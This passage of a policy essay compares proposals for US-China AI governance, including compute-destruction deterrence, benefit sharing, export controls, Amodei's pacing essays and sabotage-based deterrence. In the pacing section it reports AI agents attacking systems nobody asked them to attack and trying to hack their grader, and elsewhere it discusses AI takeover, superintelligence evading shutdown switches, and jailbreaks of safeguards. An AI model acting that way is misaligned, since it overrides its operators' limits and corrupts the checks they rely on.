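Chips would keep accumulating under Plan A, so a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might, in Kokotajlo's example, be only a month away in 2033. Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country could destroy the data centers that the other had built since the deal. If the deal broke down, both would return to roughly the computing capacity they had before it.

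In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggested two ways to arrange this. American and Chinese chips could each require a regular code from the other country to keep running. Because someone might hack such a system, the countries could also build their new data centers abroad, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. In a crisis, each could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on data centers near Washington. If Canada or Mongolia refused, the two governments would look for other hosts and offer them money, a share of the data centers or some influence over AI.

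Each country would also keep a reserve of chips, equal to its stock before the deal, that the other could not destroy. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who reviewed a draft of the plan, reports that by 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but the United States would own 80% of the reserves and China 8%. If each side destroyed the other's new data centers, the American advantage would grow from about twofold to tenfold. The threat of such attacks would therefore deter China more than the United States.

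### Who decides what is too dangerous?

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes in detail how governments would watch and threaten each other but barely covers how they would settle a disagreement. It quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, an AI's ability to pick up skills on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique because a model that kept learning could become dangerous after passing its pre-release safety tests. Chinese regulators see no problem. The two presidents "bargain and threaten", and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

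Agreements usually exist to limit this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to allow outcomes that a contest of power would not produce. The critic argues that without a dispute procedure, Plan A only lets governments use force with better information, which favors the stronger side. The critic also doubts that anyone could create one, because two members have no way to break a tie and neither would let other countries outvote it. MIRI's draft treaty includes a council, but each leading power has a veto, so the dispute over continual learning could end in deadlock there too.

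One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better design. The author argued that openness and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present, even if governments had to improvise case by case. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo comparing the arrangement to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials were in constant contact despite deep distrust. But those governments agreed on who the enemy was, while the governments in the 2031 episode disagree about whether there is a danger at all.

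The critic also argued that a government might use the power to destroy chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI than America's, Beijing could gain by destroying everyone's new data centers. Under nuclear deterrence, radar can give a clear signal of a missile launch, but judging that an AI project had become dangerous would depend on experts who often disagree. Each side would therefore have more reason to fear that the other might act on a mistake or a pretext.

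The critic's other concern is surveillance. In this future nearly all work involves AI, and nearly all AI runs in data centers that governments can monitor. The plan would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide serve customers without keeping records, and another 100 million do so on a probabilistic basis. Up to 100 billion would have no such privacy, so only about a millionth of the total would be fully private. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a halt, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. The author also said Plan A would still work with much more private use and without its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models.

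### Would the slowdown make a later race worse?

Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piled up beside a fire. By the estimate Davidson uses, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. After n tenfold increases, the speed-up is:

S = 5^n

If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, the plan's two increases by 2033 would make it 25 times faster, and four by 2040 would make it 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Larsen's best guess is six rather than five, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Over four tenfold increases, that range gives a speed-up of 150 to about 4,000. One reader of Davidson's essay objected that some experiments take a week however many chips a researcher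 has. That makes the shortest times doubtful, but an explosion that took even a month would leave the other country little time to respond. A government that broke the deal could also immediately use all the methods the Consortium had banned, because the researchers who found them would have had to publish them.

Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to prevent this, and Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. It would have to detect the violation and destroy the chips almost at once. Within a few days, the intelligence explosion might be over, or the violator might have sent troops to defend its data centers. The government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could soon rebuild. Since its rival would retaliate, both countries would lose most of their physical economies. The fear of retaliation that keeps each side from attacking under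 nuclear deterrence would here discourage a government from punishing a violator. The violator might also have already copied its new AI to a safe place.

As a possible fix, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance for a person to recognize a false alarm.

Davidson leans toward a different plan, which would stop the growth in chips and raise capability slowly through better software. This would leave less computing capacity for a later race, but software leaks more easily than hardware, and efficient systems may reason in neuralese. Larsen accepts that Plan A could change one of its central choices and limit compute instead of algorithms, and thinks this would be easier to enforce. Davidson isn't sure which version is safer.

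Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and algorithms. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed the new data centers, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has now, and its victory could put a single dictator in charge of the world. Davidson still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of a global dictatorship.

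### Could the two governments carry it out?

Even if both leaders wanted the deal, their governments might be unable to implement it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan requires each country to have the other's institutional strengths. The United States would have to direct private laboratories and reorganize data centers at a speed more typical of China, but Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and treaties need the Senate's consent. China would have to accept independent audits and report honestly on work with military links, though its institutions are poorly suited to either and the Communist Party resists outside limits on its power.

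A shared fear of AI also does not settle how to divide the gains. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would make the deal attractive to Beijing, but Friedman thinks those terms would make it unacceptable to Washington. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman also expects the vulnerable data centers to cause instability, because in a crisis each government would be tempted to strike before it lost the ability to do so.

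The scenario's method, which assumes wise American leadership from the start, can answer part of this criticism. Kokotajlo told Axios that a good plan is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it. That is a fair defense of an ambitious goal, but it doesn't answer Friedman's complaint that a scenario meant to test a policy takes for granted the political change the policy requires. Larsen says the team is especially uncertain about the scenario's domestic governance, and asks for proposals on how to design a regulator that companies could not capture.

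A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the scenario also does not consider nationalization. If American politicians came to fear superintelligence this much, they might nationalize the AI companies, and the reader thought existing law would let them. Nationalization would conflict with the authors' aim of spreading advanced AI among many companies, because a government that owned the leading laboratories would have good reason to keep their methods secret.

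### Regulating at home first

The critic Richard Ngo objected that *AI 2040* assumes the United States cannot regulate AI seriously until China does the same, although many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do. This persuaded Kokotajlo, who now thinks the scenario should have begun with American regulation, followed by talks with China only if China raced ahead.

One tentative suggestion in the 80,000 Hours interview is to require frontier companies to spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and 20% on research and training. They now spend perhaps half on research and training. Officials could check the split without knowing much about the work, and customers might pay a little less because more capacity would be available. Kokotajlo guesses that AI progress would slow by 25% to 50%. The upper end matches Larsen's estimate of how compute affects speed, under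 which cutting research compute from 50% to 20% of the total would roughly halve the pace of an intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo argues that China would gain only a little ground if the United States slowed down, because Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress. They copy published ideas, distill American models and probably benefit from espionage, so slowing American research would slow Chinese research too. This answers the claim that restraint by one country hands the lead to its rival, but only while China is behind. As Chinese companies catch up, they will have less to copy and make more discoveries of their own, so an American slowdown will hold them back less.

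## The case for sharing access, benefits or development

A government that is behind in AI has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. If it gained from the leader's technology, it might do better by stopping than by trying to catch up. Some researchers therefore want agreements to share what AI produces as well as limit who can build it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government could win agreements by offering other states money or monitored access to private cutting-edge models.

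*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 Centre for the Governance of AI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, describes two ways that sharing AI's benefits could encourage safer development. A government could offer benefits only to countries that follow agreed safety rules, so a country that left the agreement would lose them. Sharing could also leave the losers of an AI race better off, so countries would take fewer risks to win. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for the conditional offer. Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognized their right to civilian nuclear technology. But it also created a lasting inequality between countries with nuclear weapons and those without, which has become more contentious over time.

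Sharing can also encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which technical help narrows the gap and leads a country that had thought it could not win to compete. Sharing money carries less of this risk, although the recipient government can spend it on chips.

### What a country could share

These options run roughly from least to most risky for the giver. The amount shared also matters, since a large shipment of chips could be riskier than a minor safety technique.

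| Option | What the receiver gains | Can the giver take it back? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from AI | Money for any purpose | It can stop future payments | Nothing about the technology |
| Use of a model through an online service | The model's abilities, without the cost of developing it | Yes, at once | The model's answers, which can help train a copy |
| Computing capacity | The means to run or train its own models | Remote access, yes; delivered chips, no | Little about the giver's models |
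| Safety methods | Safer models | No | Part of how the giver trains its models |
| Model weights | A model it can run and alter without permission | No | The model's design, and abilities that safeguards normally block |
| Joint development | The skill to build the next model | No, because researchers remember what they learned | Nearly everything |

AI companies could share income by promising in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, an idea known as the Windfall Clause. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people abroad. Governments have a poor record on promises to share income abroad. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 gave more than that.

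A developer that offers a model as an online service keeps the model, so it can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who break the rules. Remote access to chips gives their owner similar control. The owner can also check whether a customer is training a large model, whereas a country that receives the chips can use them for anything. Even ordinary commercial access to models would be a concession to China, because in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded it from their services.

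Governments have a reason to share safety methods because an accident in one country can harm others. The United States already gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. But sharing safety research can also help a rival compete, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful. Plan A goes much further and proposes publishing nearly all frontier research.

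### A single international project

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Governments would pool their resources to train frontier models for everyone's benefit, and might find one project easier to secure than many. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a stricter version for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. A treaty would allow only the consortium to build the most advanced AI. Member governments would run it together and share the benefits, so countries that could not compete alone would gain some influence.

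The difficulty is deciding whom to admit. The consortium would screen researchers for expertise, conflicts of interest and security risks, while trying to recruit from many countries. If it admitted Chinese researchers, they would learn how to build frontier AI and could take that knowledge home, but excluding them would give China little reason to accept the monopoly.

Other proposals start with allies. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, alongside an agreement on chips modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would be easier to set up but would leave the US-China rivalry in place.

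### A company modeled on Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on the example of Intelsat, which the United States founded in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Intelsat owned and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members invested money and paid to use the network. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data.

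Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country used the satellite network. The United States began with 60.1% and could not fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed members with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning some European support. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and ban other frontier training on their territory. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules would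 receive 10% for free, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. The other founders could not act without the United States.

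China could buy shares and join, but MacAskill presumes that Washington would refuse to accept it as a founder. If China instead stayed outside and stopped training frontier models, it would receive cheap access to the project's AI through a restricted service, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some of the free shares. Half of the free shares would be divided equally among countries and half by population. With about 17% of the world's people, China would get roughly 0.9% of the project. Since only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, China would have to buy more shares to get a seat.

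This is a small return for giving up the world's second-largest AI industry. The original Intelsat is also weak evidence that such a company could bring in a rival, because the Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system in 1971. Intelsat is better evidence that the United States can share control with its allies and still benefit.

Joint ownership might not slow AI development. Forethought proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, to give the project a lead that would later allow it to proceed more cautiously. If China refused to stop, it would face a stronger competitor and might race harder.

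### Leaving development to companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AI with private companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps with each country limited to 20%. If the United States instead ran an AGI project by itself, about 96% of the world's people would have no stake in it. Bostrom hopes that foreign investors would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned, and that powerful shareholders would resist any attempt to seize it.

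A government may own shares in an AI company but have little control over it. In Bostrom's example, a company issues three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and reserves the second and third for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. Suppose 90% of the shares are in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third. A government that owned 20% of the company, all in the first class, would have less than 2% of the votes. The host government would also keep the power to regulate the company or halt its work. The United States could therefore let China profit from American AI without giving it much influence over the technology.

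Plan A also leaves development to existing companies. Astral Codex Ten calls the other countries that join "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says the plan's offer to them isn't strictly necessary, because none of them alone can do much with AI. China's own companies, by contrast, would keep working and be allowed to catch up, so China would not depend on an American promise of access.

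### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under international control. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had asked a group of experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to design a system. The experts proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous operations, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and license countries to do safer work, such as medical research.

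Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and proposed that no country be able to veto those punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterward.

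Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan had several problems, any of which might have been enough to make it fail. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and expected very different things from an agreement. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had led the Soviet Union to speed up its own bomb project. By mid-1946, around the time Baruch presented the plan, the US administration had given up any hope it once had of an agreement. The negotiations had failed by the end of that year, though according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

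The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own work long before it could be sure that the United States would disarm. An offer of AI access could have the same flaw if the country that is behind must stop its own work first and receives most of the benefits later.

The failure of one such offer in the early Cold War does not show that every such offer will fail, but AI might make agreement harder in one respect. Once a country can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, building more adds little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop adding to a country's power, so a country that stops developing it may have more to lose each year.

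### A test case: access in return for stopping

If the United States offered China secure use of its best model, and China agreed in return to stop training frontier models, China would get a better model at once and save a lot of money. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected that in 2028 a leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion and the computers for it about $20.6 billion. But China would give up its independence and, in time, lose many of its experienced researchers.

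An offer of access is worth less to countries that are close behind the leader, and those are the countries whose restraint matters most. A country without advanced AI could gain many years of progress. If Chinese companies are only months behind, access would gain them only those months, unless the gap is likely to grow.

China would also have to judge whether the United States would keep its word. Let K be the value to China of keeping its program, A the value of the deal if the United States honors it, and B the value if the United States cuts off access after China has stopped. If p is the probability that the United States honors the deal, China gains by accepting when:

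p × A + (1 − p) × B > K

This is the same as:

p > (K − B) ÷ (A − B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 50, A is 70 and B is 10. China should accept only if it thinks the chance that the United States will keep its promise is above 67%. If China can keep its chips and research teams ready to restart, and this raises B to 40, the required chance falls to 33%. The deal becomes much easier for China to accept, but the United States has to worry more about a sudden restart.

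### Would the leader keep its promise?

Many countries have reason to doubt Washington, even though they are friendlier with it than China is. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a state that relies on American or Chinese AI could have its service restricted, degraded or cut off, and that the provider could copy sensitive data sent to the model. They want middle powers to build frontier AI together instead.

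The promise is hardest to trust if the leader builds superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to do so might be able to disarm every other military and stop anyone else from building a rival system. It could choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to. By then the leader would no longer need what the other country had offered in return.

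One reply is to give other countries leverage over a leading country that breaks its word. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's data centers outside the United States and giving every founder access to switches that could shut them down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds would have to agree to decrypt it. Bostrom similarly suggests that host countries could seize data centers on their soil as a last resort.

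Forethought's design gives these protections to the founders, so they would reassure Japan or Germany more than China. The United States could give China a switch and part of the key, but China might use them to gain an advantage in an unrelated crisis. Switches also work only as long as neither the AI nor its owners can get around them, and a superintelligence probably could.

Intelsat offers some more encouraging evidence. To get a quick agreement in 1964, the United States promised to renegotiate the terms later, expecting to lose influence as a result. It kept that promise, and the new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40% and ended American management of the network. But the United States had expected its technical lead to shrink anyway, and losing control of satellites did not threaten its security. An AI leader's advantage could grow after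 a deal, which would make the leader less willing to give up control.

A stronger reply is to limit the leading country too. If the United States also stopped short of superintelligence, it could not easily become so powerful that it no longer needed China's cooperation. It could still cut off access, but China would have time to restart its program. The promise of access is therefore more credible if both countries slow down than if China stops alone in exchange for it.

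### Would access help the other side catch up?

Access would give the other side material for distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in January 2025 that it had greatly improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model, R1. If ten million people in China each asked an American model ten questions a day, they would collect 100 million answers daily. A developer could get 800,000 useful examples from less than 1% of one day's answers. Limits on individual users would do little to prevent this if a government organized the copying.

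*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that developers already restrict access to prevent imitation. They can return a model's conclusions without its detailed reasoning, offer a finished product such as a medical assistant instead of a general model, or offer an older model. Each measure makes copying harder, but it also makes access less valuable, which gives China less reason to stop.

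Copying a model by training another on its answers usually produces a weaker model, and the copier needs new answers whenever the original improves. The United States could stop providing them. China would also have promised not to train frontier models, so a large copying project would break the agreement, and inspectors might notice the computing power it used. They would have more trouble finding small training runs, which can still produce useful models.

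Measures to prevent copying can conflict with measures to prevent broken promises of access. If the United States keeps the model at home and offers it through a restricted service, it can protect its secrets, but it can also cut China off at any time. Placing the model in a data center in China makes it harder to cut off access but also makes the weights easier to steal. Joint guards and divided encryption keys might help with both problems, though each government would have to trust equipment that the other could try to compromise.

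Plan A's supporters would instead let China catch up. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo saying that other companies and countries should be able to reach the frontier, because a large gap would leave too much power with whoever was ahead. If both countries must stop at the same level, copying cannot take China past the United States. But the United States would still lose its lead, which is part of Davidson's worry about the plan.

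## The case for restraint by pressure through chips, trade and threats of sabotage

Instead of offering China access, the United States could make it harder, more expensive or more dangerous for China to keep developing AI. It already limits China's supply of advanced chips, and it could restrict other trade or threaten to sabotage a Chinese project. Some supporters of pressure want the United States to gain a lead so large that it needs no agreement, while others want to push China into an agreement. The best-known proposal for deterrence would rely on each country's fear that the other will sabotage its largest projects, rather than on a treaty.

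In October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also bind foreign companies that use American technology. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in The Cairo Review, American officials at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but the policy soon became an effort to slow China in particular.

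### Keeping China behind

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they acted quickly. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and says they copy American models, so the policies it recommends would help its business.

Anthropic argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies rush products to market and governments hesitate to regulate them. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also fears what the Communist Party would do with the best AI. Mass repression has always needed many human enforcers, and AI could replace them.

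Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if the United States is far ahead. A large lead would give democracies time to write rules for AI and give Beijing a reason to cooperate.

The plan depends on chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier, which Anthropic attributes to their talented researchers and to two gaps in American policy. The first is that they can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centers. The second is that they can distill American models, which they do through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic wants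 the government to stop both practices, and cites a study estimating that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also treats AI as a race that the United States must win, but unlike Anthropic, it shows no interest in slowing down. It calls for less regulation, faster construction of data centers, exports of American AI to friendly countries, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. It proposes no joint limits with China. From this point of view, a shared limit would hold back the leader most, and negotiating one would give Beijing influence over American industry.

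### How much time would tighter controls buy?

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm published on December 2, 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would double the gap in computing capacity in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms can use to twelve times. A rough calculation turns this into a delay. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *a* each year. If the American advantage in compute grows from g₁ to g₂, Chinese developers must wait for better algorithms to make up the difference:

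extra delay in years = ln(g₂ ÷ g₁) ÷ ln(a)

With the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's researchers assume, doubling the gap adds about 7.6 months to the American lead. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, puts the current lead at six months to a year, so the new lead would be about 14 to 20 months, which is within Anthropic's range. The calculation assumes that both countries use the same share of their chips for training and that China copies as much as it does now.

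If AI systems sped up research so much that *a* rose to ten, the same doubling would add less than four months. The gap in ability between the two countries would be just as large, but people working on safety would have less time.

Export controls may also achieve less than planned. Steinfeld (2025) accepts the goal of slowing China but concludes that in many ways the controls do not, or may not, serve it.

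A lead over China also does not reduce competition among American companies. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Silicon Valley's leaders cite China as their reason to race, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. A company 18 months ahead of every Chinese developer might still be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, and it could not safely use the 18 months to proceed more cautiously unless that rival did too.

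### Amodei's pacing essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the United States use part of its lead in AI to work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter, he suggested that a country two years ahead might take six months to make its systems safe and still stay in front. If the United States and China were level, the United States would have to worry both about China's AI being unsafe and about China using it to dominate others. Export controls appealed to Amodei because they offered the United States a way to stay ahead without speeding up its own development.

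*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned this idea into a public proposal in September. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to contribute so much to building the next generation of AI that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second is an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

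Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. Today's models show many of the faults researchers need to study, so another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models during that time but spend longer making each one safe.

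The essay asks for three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult, so they would need government help.
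- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei adds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. McGuire estimates that lead at six months to a year, which is less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The United States would therefore have to increase its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

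In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks as a voluntary first step, but rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

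In the November essay, Amodei calls for the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he supports three bills on chip controls. He needs both cooperation and export controls. In Rhodium Group's account of his position, if AI-driven research is dangerous enough to require speed limits, the United States can accept them only if something slows China at the same time.

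In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that Amodei should set its speed. Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public when the essay appeared, so a slowdown might protect its position. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably, which could mean that the fear is sincere or that the largest companies would welcome rules they had helped to write. The November essay's call for laws partly answers this objection, because laws would not depend on the companies' goodwill.

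Bauschard objects that "a lead in AI" could mean many things. The United States might have the best models while China has more robots and factories, and a military needs all of these. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that American AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey its government. This seems unfair, because Amodei says in the passage Bauschard quotes that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control, and would threaten democracies militarily if they kept it. Bauschard's more serious worry is that Beijing, faced with an overwhelming American lead, might see a last chance to act and move against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the lead became permanent.

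### Waiting until China thinks it has lost

McGuire sees an American lead in AI as the way to get an agreement with China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which McGuire wrote during the Washington summit in September 2026, argues that the two countries will eventually need a deal but are extremely unlikely to reach one now. Both want to reduce the dangers of AI, but they care more about leading in it, and China still believes it can overtake the United States.

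McGuire's evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where almost every treaty was a deal between equals. SALT II in 1979, START in 1991 and New START in 2010 set identical limits on each side's missiles and bombers. SALT I, in 1972, let the Soviet Union keep more missiles but did not limit the number of warheads per missile, which preserved an American advantage and kept the overall balance even.

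The clearest exception is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, where the Soviet Union was ahead, and left out those launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was ahead. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms after concluding that the Soviet Union could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire therefore wants Washington to take steps that would convince Beijing it cannot catch up and should make a deal soon.

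Rivals of unequal strength can evidently agree on limits that leave their main competition open. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, the United States had several times as many warheads. McGuire notes that the ban applied equally to both and came after each had tested extensively. It also let them keep testing underground, so neither had to stop developing weapons. The ban therefore required much less of the weaker side than a halt to development would have.

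Pressure may also work too slowly. The Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty 38 years after testing its first atomic bomb, and if superintelligence is only a few years away, China may not yield in time. Chinese officials also know how the Cold War ended. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls that when he told a counterpart in Beijing that the two superpowers had needed more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

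### Threatening to throttle China's progress

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Simon Goldstein, thinks China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the United States to be prepared to threaten throttling, which would cut off supplies that China needs, to win a deal that restrains both countries. McGuire, by contrast, would use pressure to make China accept a deal that preserves the American lead.

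The numbers in the example about trading access for restraint can show how a threat might work. There, keeping its own program was worth 50 to China, an honored deal 70 and a broken one 10, so China should have accepted if it saw more than a 67% chance that the United States would keep its word. Suppose that throttling reduces the value of China's program from 50 to 30. The required chance becomes:

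(30 − 10) ÷ (70 − 10) = 33%

But the threat helps only if China expects relief when it signs. If it expects the restrictions to continue, an honored deal is worth less too, perhaps 40. The required chance is then (30 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10), which is 67% again, so Washington has gained nothing from the pressure. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use chip controls both to preserve a permanent lead and to obtain a deal, because Washington cannot offer to relax controls that it will keep whatever China does.

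Trade restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade, and recommends separating only selected industries. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons. Within weeks, under a truce, Beijing suspended those limits and Washington suspended a new export rule of its own. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of such disruption was reshaping American strategy. Beijing may therefore doubt that the United States would carry out a much larger threat.

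Thorbecke would keep AI safety out of economic bargaining. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. If the United States threatened China's economy to obtain a slowdown in AI development, the threats would seem to confirm this suspicion and make it harder for Chinese officials worried about AI to argue for restraint.

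### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage could restrain both countries without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

Suppose the United States began an all-out project to build superintelligence. China would be in danger, along with everyone else, if the United States lost control of the AI, and might be disarmed if the United States kept control. Either result would threaten China's survival, so China would have good reason to disable the project first, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one. If each side expects sabotage, neither should start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this condition already exists and call it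 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armies want the abilities it would forbid. It argues that without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and without a threat of force, governments would break their promises. The paper also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, arguing that satellites could easily find its data center and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to gain control over superintelligence.

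A government could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly spoil the training or make the chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the developers might not realize anyone had attacked them. The attacker could then move to overt cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, then to missiles against data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

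For threats of sabotage to deter anyone, governments must be able to detect a dangerous project, disable it in time, and convince their rivals that they would. Each condition is open to doubt.

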